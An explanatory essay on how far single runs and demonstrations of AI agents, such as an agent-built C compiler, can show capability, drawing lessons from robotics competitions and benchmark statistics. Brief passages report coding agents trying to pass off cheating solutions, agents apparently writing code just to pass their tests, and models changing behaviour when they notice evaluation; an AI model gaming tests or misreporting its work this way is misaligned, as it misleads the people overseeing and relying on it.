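# What robotics competitions teach about judging AI agents from single runs and demonstrations

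## What is a one-off evaluation of an AI agent?

A one-off evaluation of an AI agent is a judgement of what the agent can do, based on one or a few attempts at a task. Much of what the public knows about the most capable agents comes from such evaluations, such as those of a compiler that a group of agents wrote in two weeks, a shop that an agent ran for several weeks, and a video game that an agent played on a public stream. The alternative is a controlled benchmark, which other people can repeat because its tasks, conditions and scoring are fixed. Researchers disagree about how much a one-off evaluation proves, and roboticists had much the same disagreement about competitions and demonstrations long before.

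### Agents, runs and success rates

An AI agent is a model combined with a scaffold, and it can work through a task of many steps with little human help. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or click a button by itself. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It passes the model's output to a command line or a web browser, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle. The same model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an evaluation measures the two together.

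A run is one complete attempt at a task under stated conditions. It can last minutes or weeks and include many separate sessions with the model. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently, partly because most models generate text with some randomness. Evaluators therefore estimate an agent's chance of success. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts and no attempt influences the next, its pass@1 is 50%, its pass@4 is about 94%, and its pass^4 is about 6%. It is very likely to succeed at least once in four attempts, but a user who needs it to work four times in a row can't rely on it.

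### Four kinds of one-off evaluation

In a long case study, someone gives an agent one large task and publishes an account of what happened. For example, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used a Claude model to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes this project and nine others in a survey of the field.

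A livestream or ongoing experiment has no fixed end, and outsiders can often watch the failures as they happen. In February 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red. The agent was stuck in one part of the game for about 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25. Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an agent manage a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money in the first phase and earned a weekly profit in the second, though Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving stock away.

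In a contest, such as one in programming or mathematics, an organiser sets the task, the time and the scoring. In a developer's announcement, the company whose system is being shown makes all of those choices and also decides whether to publish. An OpenAI employee reported in February 2026 that the model GPT-5.3 Codex had worked alone for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation or live demonstration of that tool. The categories overlap, since many case studies come from employees of the company that made the model.

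### Why evaluators run them

Once the best agents score near the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and its makers have to publish a harder one. Kapoor and colleagues still count SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, among the benchmarks with room for higher scores, but that room is shrinking fast. Oriel reported in *Advancing Frontier Scientific Capabilities, Today and Tomorrow*, an exhibitor's talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, that scores rose from 4.6% to 59% on SciCode within a year, and from 8% to 50% on Humanity's Last Exam.

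A rise in benchmark scores may also overstate how much a model has improved at the work the benchmark represents. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A benchmark also needs a precise task and an automatic score, so any task that can serve as a benchmark can also be used for training. A model can therefore become very good at tasks that resemble the test without becoming equally good at that work. Keeping the test questions secret offers limited protection if developers train on similar questions.

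Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do. An agent that could do a job may score zero because a website showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A person can solve these puzzles for the agent during a single long run, but not across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

Repeating these evaluations would also be expensive. The C compiler described below cost about $20,000, and an experiment in which an agent published an iPhone app cost about $1,000. Repeating the compiler project a hundred times would cost about $2 million. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators often do not need the repetitions, because large samples measure average performance, while an early warning depends on the best an agent can do with ample resources and some help. If an agent can do something today at great expense, many people may soon be able to do it cheaply, so an early warning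 gives institutions time to prepare.

### Open-world evaluations

The same authors call this practice open-world evaluation. An agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task once or a few times, and evaluators judge the result mainly by closely reading what the agent did. The authors place this at the far end of a range that starts with single questions and answers, followed by open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that score only the outcome, and agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions. They use five criteria to place an evaluation on that range.

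| Criterion | Typical of a benchmark | Typical of an open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test |
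| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score | In-depth analysis of logs |

No single criterion determines whether a project counts as a one-off evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues include the Pokémon stream and the C compiler, even though both took place in sandboxes, because they fit the rest of the pattern. Not every impressive use of an agent qualifies. When Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in Firefox, its main aim was to get the flaws repaired. Kapoor and colleagues would call such work an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

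The third criterion concerns the number of tasks, not the number of runs. An evaluator with enough money could give an agent one messy task fifty times and read all fifty logs. "One-off evaluation" refers to the number of runs, but it is broader in another respect because it also includes a contest entry that a jury scores on the final answer alone.

The paper lists seven limitations of its method, most of which follow from its criteria. The agent may use the live internet, which changes, so a year later the web may contain a finished solution. Even today it can be hard to tell whether an agent was competent or just searched successfully. People may also step in, which makes it harder to separate the agent's achievement from theirs. The judgement depends on experts spending a great deal of time reading, and they will still miss things, because the log of one long task can run to hundreds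 of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The remaining three concern repetition. Other groups cannot reproduce a run exactly, and two groups that attempt nominally the same task may not get comparable results. With so few runs, the difference between two attempts by one agent can exceed the difference between two agents, so these evaluations cannot rank models. A success under favourable conditions is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators report pass@k for a large k, or successes per dollar, where they can afford to.

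They accept the loss of standardisation because they think it is part of what makes benchmarks misleading at the frontier. That is a fair reason to use messy tasks, but it doesn't justify trying them only once. They are tried only once because of the cost.

### The C compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Since 1987, thousands of people have contributed to GCC, the compiler that most Linux developers use.

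*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an attempt to have agents write such a program. Carlini gave sixteen agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, the task of writing from scratch a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. They had no internet access. A simple scaffold ran the agents in a loop, opening a new session whenever one finished its last, and each agent claimed work by writing a small text file so that no other agent would take it. The nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks make up one run, which produced about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 in model usage.

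Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that guided the agents, and he kept changing them during the run. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. He then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for bugs in a different group of files. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues classify his role as monitoring, but these changes would count as interventions if the term covers every human action that helps an agent continue.

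The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that started up on three families of processor. It could also compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini wrote that it was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, and he listed its faults. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

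Within hours, a user reported that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong places. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a longer comparison. The new compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them into a working kernel failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini may have got further because he used GCC's assembler and linker. The new compiler also built the database SQLite, which gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to complete a test that a GCC build without optimisation finished in about ten seconds.

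Wrong code is a more serious problem than slow code, and the best evidence on it comes from Regehr (2026), whose research group built two tools that test compilers with random programs. He started from a user's report that the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair each bug he found. After eleven repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each tool exposed no further mistranslation.

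That result bears on a prediction by Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he also saw signs that the agents had written code to pass their tests, and doubted that the compiler would cope well with anything beyond them. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design was too specialised to repair, but the compiler needed only eleven fixes for the part of C that his tools cover. Regehr was still unimpressed by the product, and wrote that production compiler developers would not find it useful even as a prototype.

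So readers who agreed on most of the facts still drew opposite conclusions. Critics compared the compiler with GCC, while enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before. The preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Kapoor and colleagues blame the disagreement on an unclear statement of what the project measured, and make the same complaint about a web browser that agents built for the software company Cursor. This is slightly unfair to Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find what models can "just barely achieve". But he also presented the project as a lesson in scaffold design, and the claim that spread was that the compiler could build Linux.

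A clearer statement of purpose would still have left some questions open. Lattner found nothing new in the design and thought it was obvious that the model had learned from the code of existing compilers. On that view, the project is good evidence that agents can assemble a large system from well-known parts when the tests are excellent, but much weaker evidence about software with no similar predecessors.

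### Three problems

Anyone can download the compiler and test it, but this won't show whether sixteen fresh agents, given the same start, would get as far again. This is the problem of run-to-run variance. Testing the compiler also won't show how much of the success came from the model's ability and how much from the preparation of an expert who focused on tests and kept improving them. And readers don't know how many similar projects failed and went unpublished, because developers have more reason to announce successes than failures.

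Roboticists faced these problems first because every trial of a robot takes hardware, staff and time. They had to judge machines from a few runs long before software agents took on tasks that last for weeks. They also showed their machines in public demonstrations and competitions, where a team's preparation mattered a great deal and spectators seldom saw the earlier failed attempts.

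## What did roboticists argue about competitions and controlled benchmarks?

In the early 2000s, a robotics group typically tested its robot in its own laboratory, on tasks it had chosen, and often offered a video as proof that the robot worked. Critics agreed that this was weak evidence, but some wanted competitions and others wanted experiments that another laboratory could repeat. One philosopher warned that roboticists could get better and better at their own tests without getting much closer to building the machines they wanted.

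### Behnke's case for competitions

The argument for competitions starts from a complaint about videos. Behnke, in *Robot Competitions* (2006), compared "proof by video" to proof by example. A robot that works once on film may fail on the next attempt or under slightly less controlled conditions. Filming fifty attempts in the same room would rule out a lucky take, but it would not show whether the robot depends on that room's lighting or floor.

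Behnke, who built humanoid robots at the University of Freiburg, thought competitions avoided some of these difficulties. Every team has to make its robot do the same task in an unfamiliar place at a set time, so observers can compare the teams directly. Hauser, Watson and colleagues, including Behnke, make the same case in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024), a paper about a contest for remotely operated robots. They add that laboratories often build a robot for one task environment and test it in "overly favorable conditions".

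One of his two main examples was RoboCup, a yearly championship that began in 1997 and is best known for robot football. The other was the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. In March 2004, none of the vehicles got very far. In October 2005, five of the 23 finalists completed the 213-kilometre course. The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, whose vehicles took the first three places, had driven hundreds of kilometres over similar terrain beforehand. A group in its own laboratory can keep filming until something works, but these teams had to race on a set date, and everyone could see how badly the first race went.

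Behnke conceded that a competition evaluates a whole system. When one robot does better than another, it is often unclear which component made the difference, because a robot may fail through poor perception, a wrong decision or a faulty motor. The Grand Challenge narrowed the possibilities a little, because a skilled person could have driven the course in an ordinary off-road car. The main difficulty was therefore perceiving the road and deciding how to drive, though that still covers most of what the software did. Behnke wanted competitions to also test subsystems separately, and teams to publish detailed technical descriptions afterwards.

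### What Team Osaka's three titles show

Behnke argued that the competitions in RoboCup's humanoid league provide an objective performance measure despite the randomness of football games. As evidence, he cited Team Osaka, which had just won the league's overall title for the third time in a row.

Such a streak is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If ten equally good teams entered every year and luck decided the title, the first year's winner would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning the next two. Behnke chose his example after seeing the results, though, and the chance of such a streak in at least one of RoboCup's five football leagues would be nearly one in twenty. But another team also finished second in both 2005 and 2006. Osaka was very probably better than its rivals at whatever the league rewarded.

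The titles don't show why Osaka won. The team had built its own robots and given them cameras that could see in all directions. It may have won because of those cameras, or because of a steadier walk, a larger budget or more experience with the rules. Any advantage that lasted from year to year would produce the same run of victories. The overall title also combined several events, and other teams won the footrace and one of the penalty competitions, so combining the results differently might have produced a different champion.

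Goal counts are therefore "objective" only in a limited sense. Anybody can count goals without relying on a jury's taste, but you can't tell from the count which ability produced them. The same problem would arise if an AI agent won the same programming contest three years running, because its developer would probably have kept the same engineers, scaffold and computing budget along with its models.

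Behnke had a stake in the matter. He had written the league's rules for 2006 and competed in it with his own team, NimbRo, which was the runner-up in both years. He was therefore judging a test he had helped design, but that is no reason to dismiss his argument, which credits a rival with the better robot.

### How competitions bias research

In *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) describe how, over almost twenty years of events, competitors learned the rules and their robots came to fit them. They also credit competitions with reducing the self-censorship of ordinary publication, because a failure in front of an audience is obvious, while negative results are hard to find in journals. The cause of the failure may remain unclear, but people at least start asking about it.

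Their main complaint concerns special-purpose solutions. In RoboCup's league for small wheeled robots, success depended heavily on fast drives that could move in any direction, powerful kicking devices, and a rotating bar that kept the ball attached to the robot. None of these has an equivalent in human football, and all are easier to develop than good artificial intelligence. Anderson and colleagues thought the devices would probably never disappear, because teams have a large say in the rules and those that have invested in a device want it to stay legal. The devices also make matches fast and exciting, and RoboCup needs spectators. Sony's robot dogs likewise stayed in the competition long after Sony stopped making them, partly because the public found them cute.

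Scoring rules can also reward the wrong thing. In the 2005 rescue competition, a team could multiply its points by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator could spot a victim through the robot's camera, then report that victim again by heat, motion and carbon dioxide. Teams could therefore earn extra points for adding sensors without finding more victims.

A small incident at RoboCup 1999 raises a stronger objection to Behnke's argument. One team showed that the centre lines on the field were two millimetres wider than the rules specified, and claimed that its vision system could not cope. One of the paper's authors had to repaint the lines at two in the morning. Behnke valued competitions because they force robots to work in unfamiliar places, but a detailed rulebook can make every venue nearly identical. The robot then depends on the conditions in the rulebook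 much as it once depended on those in the laboratory. Lattner had a similar suspicion about the C compiler and its tests.

Looser tasks cause a different problem. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, held competitions in which robots served snacks to guests or tried to register for and take part in a conference. These tasks were so far beyond the robots of the time that the organisers encouraged teams to demonstrate only part of a task. As a result, Anderson and colleagues found the entries extremely difficult to compare.

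They recommended testing each robot on many different tasks. In HuroCup, a competition for humanoid robots that they helped to organise, one robot had to enter eight events in 2009, including a sprint, a marathon of 42.195 metres, weightlifting, basketball and a climbing wall. The organisers added up the scores, so teams rarely tried a special throwing motor, which might help in basketball but whose weight would hurt the robot in the running and lifting events. The organisers also changed tasks instead of banning equipment. When about half the teams used infrared distance sensors to avoid obstacles, the organisers added holes and gates that such sensors could not easily detect, and fewer teams used the sensors afterwards.

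These examples show that a broad competition can discourage specialised hardware. But Anderson and colleagues report no test of whether the winning robots coped better with tasks outside the eight events, which someone who wants a general robot needs to know.

### Competitions and experiments

Even a fair and broad competition may not be an experiment. Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015), in *Competitions for Benchmarking*, distinguish competitions from experiments by their purpose. An experiment evaluates a specific hypothesis, whereas a competition usually evaluates the general abilities of robot systems. To test whether a second camera helps a robot grasp cups, an experimenter would add the camera and keep everything else fixed. A competition organiser who wants to know which robot is best at helping in a flat lets everything about the robots vary at once. Osaka's titles were hard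 to interpret because nobody had set up the league to test an explanation of why one team wins.

Amigoni and colleagues wanted to make competitions more like experiments. Scientists expect others to be able to replicate a result, and the paper divides this expectation into two parts.

A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it independently, starting from the same initial conditions and using the same techniques and type of instruments. To do this, they need full documentation of the original experiment. Publishing the code and data helps but is not enough, because the code also has to build and run to completion, and other researchers have to recreate the environment, including at least part of the robot.

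Repeatability requires an experimenter to carry out several runs, possibly at different times and places, to show that a success was not due to chance. Amigoni and colleagues ask researchers to work out how many runs they need for a statistically significant result. They also recommend testing in settings that match the published description but differ in details it leaves open. For example, if a paper does not mention the colour of the table, the robot should work on tables of several colours.

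A result can have one of these properties without the other. A company that runs its agent five hundred times on a private set of tasks may get a stable success rate that no outsider can check. Carlini's account of the C compiler is detailed enough for another group to attempt something similar, but it covers only one run. An evaluator who promises "replicable" results should explain which of the two properties they mean.

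RoCKIn, the European project behind the paper, held competitions that were also designed as benchmarks. At its first event, in Toulouse in 2014, the organisers made considerable progress on documentation. They specified the test sites closely enough for others to rebuild them and collected complete data from 52 of 76 runs, doing better on the last day than on the first. Repeatability was harder to achieve. Teams could attempt each task several times, but only the best run counted towards the ranking, so a robot was rewarded for succeeding once. Amigoni and colleagues noted that one could analyse all the runs statistically, but judged the first year's results too preliminary for any conclusion about repeatability.

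### Müller's objection to benchmarks

By this time many roboticists saw repeatable measurement as the way to make their field more scientific. The philosopher Müller (2019) was less sure. *Measuring progress in robotics* describes a "measure-target confusion", in which people choose a measure because it tracks something they care about, then work to improve the measure itself, until it gradually loses its connection to the original goal. Müller's most familiar example is the scientist who tries to raise a citation score when the aim was good science. The social scientist Donald Campbell had formulated the same idea as a law about social indicators.

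He argued that robotics is especially prone to this confusion because a benchmark has to be specific, while roboticists want machines that cope with a wide variety of situations. He recalled a speech recognition specialist who said that common benchmarks had been extremely useful to that field but had also stifled it, because researchers designed their systems for the tests and ignored information the tests left out, such as gestures and facial expressions. By his account, demonstrations were no better. A senior robotics funding official told him that the agency had more benchmarks and demonstrations than it knew what to do with, and that systems that worked beautifully at a project review might do very little afterwards.

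Müller also argued that a robot competition is a benchmark only if the robots compete against a task and the conditions are controlled well enough for someone to reproduce them elsewhere. Javelin throwers compete against a task, so an athlete can set a world record without meeting any rival. Football has no world records of that kind because teams compete against opponents, whose quality can't be held constant. Robot football fails Müller's test for the same reason. A tournament shows which team was better at the time, but not how good it was. Behnke had counted it as a merit that opponents improve and make the problem harder every year. Müller saw the opponent as an uncontrolled factor that makes it difficult to tell from match results whether a team has improved since last year.

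Müller goes too far when he writes that if a driverless car reaches a certain speed on a closed track, this "says nothing" about how it will perform on another track. It is surely some evidence, and he says later that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target. His support for the wider claim is also thin, consisting mainly of a few conversations and of comparisons with philosophy, psychology and history. The danger may be greater for AI models than for the robots he had in mind, given how developers now train those models.

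The objection also applies to competitions, since a team that fits a ball-holding bar to its robot makes the same mistake as a researcher who tunes a system to a dataset. Müller wanted to keep both kinds of test, but he asked for better benchmarks, combined with real-life testing and qualitative judgement. Kapoor and colleagues later proposed a similar approach for AI agents.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

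Most of this debate relied on principle and scattered examples, but the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals provided a much larger case. On a course modelled on a disaster site, each team's robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, carry out a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Runs were limited to one hour, and the event lasted two days. Human operators guided the robots remotely over a data connection that was often very slow.

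The teams knew most of the tasks in advance, and several had built replicas of the course, so the event was a fairly direct test of what a laboratory can learn about its own robot. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that many behaviours turned out to be fragile. The team from the Korean institute KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson's team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, had to adjust several settings that had been very stable on its replica, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Three teams, including Atkeson's, had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance despite extensive testing in simulation and on replica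 courses.

The paper's most striking comparison seems to be with Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project on walking robots. Atkeson and colleagues recall that behaviours which worked "perfectly and robustly" in their laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at a DARPA test site. This happened often, and to other teams too. Nothing in their account depends on teams competing against one another, since the robots had only moved to a site that somebody else ran.

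They concluded that roboticists had produced "many videos showing convincing robot performance", but that when the researchers did not control the test, most robots in their own field performed poorly and often fell, including older and well-tested designs. Behnke made the same complaint about proof by video, and these cases support it.

The cases come from teams' voluntary explanations of what went wrong, combined with what Atkeson and colleagues saw at the event and in videos, so they are not systematic measurements. Teams could leave things out or misremember them, and Atkeson and colleagues were competitors themselves. A team might prefer to blame an unfamiliar drill bit, but an admission of an undetected bug is easier to believe because it is less flattering. The paper also gives no success rates from the laboratories, and "worked perfectly" may describe ten practice runs or two hundred,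 so nobody can calculate how much performance dropped.

Operators' serious mistakes under time pressure also contributed to failures, and one robot performed very differently on the two days, so a single failure is weak evidence that a behaviour was fragile. KAIST won the finals despite its trouble with the drill. The reports show that careful teams, testing on close copies of the course, missed faults that appeared within an hour elsewhere. It is unclear from them how common such faults were, or whether a competition reveals them any better than a test by an outside examiner with no prize.

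### What each side had established by 2026

Roboticists now widely accept that there is a gap between how systems perform in the laboratory and how they perform elsewhere. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) write in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* that researchers often rely on their own test setups, which limits how far the results generalise, and that competitions expose the limitations of the researchers' systems.

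Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) observed some of this gap directly in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*. A panel of experts watched three robots over three years, first under controlled conditions and then in public places. In a cordoned-off part of a railway underpass, a sweeping robot removed all ten coffee spills the panel had left. In a later test on a larger area of the underpass, it spread the coffee around. A library robot did about equally badly in both settings, so moving to a public place did not always reduce performance. Each of these robots made only one scored attempt per setting, so the coffee result could easily be due to chance.

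The same study shows why it matters who counts. A litter-collecting robot worked for 41 minutes in a Munich park. The panel evaluated it on 23 items of litter that panel members had put down, and the robot missed seven. The project's internal report listed 219 collected items for the same run, but that figure included litter that was already in the park, and the automatic classification had also counted objects such as rotten leaves as cigarette butts. Only the panel's figure could show how much the robot had missed, because the panel knew how many items it had put down.

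Behnke is a co-author of this study, which is more guarded about competitions than he was in 2006. According to the study, competitions have pushed robots out of the laboratory, but they still depend on structured, predefined tasks and so cannot represent everyday use very well. More realistic tests also had a drawback, because the three robots did such different jobs that the panel could make few direct numerical comparisons between them.

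Advocates of controlled benchmarks can now quantify their main objection to competitions, which is that one or two runs per team cannot separate close rivals. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, it takes about 356 independent runs of each system to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) concludes more generally that meaningful comparison requires repeatable experiments, "not isolated demonstrations".

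Their own practice often falls short of this standard. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robots that handle objects often use only 10 to 60 runs, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. By the same calculation that gave the figure of 356, fifty runs of each system are enough only to detect a gap as large as 60% versus 85%. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) adds that tests on real robots are usually small, laboratory-based and generally not reproducible.

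Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026), in *ManipulationNet*, explain why neither side could win the argument outright. They want three things from a test of robots that handle objects. Realism means the test takes place in the physical world. Authenticity means everyone performs the same task with identical objects under the same rules, and the reported results are true. Accessibility means many groups can take part. Each established approach provides at most two.

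| Approach | Realism | Authenticity | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard objects and instructions, used in each group's own laboratory | Yes | Doubtful, because nobody checks whether groups followed the rules | Yes |
| Competition | Yes | Yes | No, because of travel, cost and fixed dates |
| Simulation | No | Yes | Yes |

Chen and colleagues see another weakness in competitions, whose conditions are hard to recreate once the event is over. But they also support Behnke on the point he cared about most, that readers have little assurance researchers followed the rules when a benchmark result appears only in a paper or video, whereas everyone at a competition can watch.

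Several recent projects try to keep the useful parts of a competition without holding the event. Chen and colleagues plan to send identical sets of objects to laboratories around the world, each of which will use its own robot. Software will deliver the instructions during the test and send the results to a central server, where a person will validate the scores. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes earlier projects in which researchers submitted their control software to run on a shared robot, which removes differences between home-made setups. It extends the idea to several sites and types of robot.

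Others have borrowed precautions from clinical trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran each system fifty times per task and condition on real robots, in random order and without telling the evaluators which system they were testing. RoboArena, a network of seven institutions, compared pairs of systems hundreds of times with similar blinding. But it did not publish margins of error or the number of runs for each system, so readers may not know how far to trust its rankings, even though the test was large and independent.

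Repeating a test still conflicts with keeping it unfamiliar. A fair comparison gives every robot the same objects in the same positions, but once a benchmark is fixed, developers may know those positions while they build their systems. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) proposes generating the arrangements at random from a starting number. Evaluators can reuse a number to give two robots the same arrangement, or choose a new one for a fresh test. This works well for objects that a program can rearrange, but it is much harder to see how anyone would generate a hundred new tasks equivalent to writing a C compiler.

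## What can one success or one failure show?

Evaluators of long tasks often have to draw conclusions from a single run. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do the task, but it is weak evidence that the agent does the task reliably, that it is better than another agent, or that its ability extends to other tasks.

Carlini's compiler, for example, showed that agents could do the task with his help. It left open how often such a project would succeed, whether a rival model would have done better, and whether agents could write less familiar kinds of software.

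### Why a success shows more than a failure

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. A failure usually leaves the question open, because an evaluator would have to rule out every other scaffold, prompt and budget that might have worked to show that the agent can't do it.

A single success on a long task is unlikely to be luck. An agent can't produce a hundred thousand lines of working code by guessing, as it might answer a multiple-choice question. It may still succeed only rarely, but sometimes a rare success is all that matters. If an attacker's agent succeeds in 2.5% of attempts and the attacker loses little by failing, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time.

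Kapoor and colleagues make a related point about evaluation awareness, the tendency of models to notice that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. They argue that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do the task, whether or not it knew about the test. In their iPhone app experiment, they therefore told the agent it was being evaluated and explained which requests for help were acceptable. They feared that it might otherwise fail because it avoided asking for help it needed.

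AI agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, limits each attempt at some of its cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under this limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit. Someone who had seen only the limited attempts at that task might have doubted the model's skill, when it only needed more tokens.

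Human guidance can matter as much as budget. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed alone, and both tried to pass off solutions that cheated. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network solved multi-step computations that were not in its training data. Claude Code's earlier failure therefore did not show that the task was beyond it, and its later success showed only that it could do the task with guidance.

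One failure is still enough to refute a claim that an agent always succeeds. A failure can also be informative when evaluators find its cause. At the DARPA finals, the Korean team's robot had trouble with a slightly longer drill bit. This showed that the team's method depended on the length of the bit, but not that the robot couldn't use a drill.

### The arithmetic of a few runs

An agent's reliability is how often it succeeds, and a few runs leave that rate very uncertain. An exact 95% interval gives the range of success rates compatible with a result. It excludes a rate only if an agent with that rate would do at least as well as the observed result, or at least as badly, less than 2.5% of the time. For one success in one run, the lower limit is 2.5%, because an agent with a lower success rate would succeed in a single run less than 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 100%, because an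 agent that always succeeds would have produced the same result.

| Result | Compatible success rates (exact 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 successes in 1 run | 0% to 97.5% |
| 0 successes in 2 runs | 0% to 84% |
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 7% to 65% |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 26% to 88% |
| 12 successes in 12 runs | 74% to 100% |

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, that neither the agent nor the task changes between them, and that the evaluator has reported every run, which readers often can't check. They also don't account for anything the evaluator knew beforehand. For example, if an agent has repeatedly completed every part of a task separately, one success at the whole task justifies more confidence than the table suggests.

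Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes a long series of successes. An agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has about a 5.2% chance of succeeding 28 times in a row and about a 4.7% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator therefore needs 29 successes in 29 runs, which would cost about $580,000 at the C compiler's price. If one run fails, the evaluator needs 45 successes in 46 runs. Showing that an agent succeeds at least half the time takes only five successes in a row, while showing 99% reliability takes 299.

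The 29-success rule is slightly more lenient than the table. It allows a 5% risk of overrating the agent, because the evaluator only worries that the true rate is too low. The table's intervals allow a 2.5% risk of error in each direction, which would require 36 successes in a row.

Comparing two agents is even harder than judging one, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time and each makes one attempt. There is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other fail, in which case spectators would see a winner even though the agents are equally reliable.

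### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has faced these difficulties with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders. According to AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

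Those three successes were enough to show that an agent could complete the attack. AISI concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them. As the table shows, the model's success rate might have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had succeeded in 3 of 10, but the difference is compatible with chance, so it doesn't establish that the success rate had doubled. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the twenty runs, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

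The two versions may still differ in ability, but ten runs of each are too few to tell. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take about 42 runs of each version, by the same calculation that gave 356 runs for 60% and 70%. The newer version probably was better, but the main evidence for this is separate from its three extra successes. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version, and notes that people who tested different versions had reached different conclusions.

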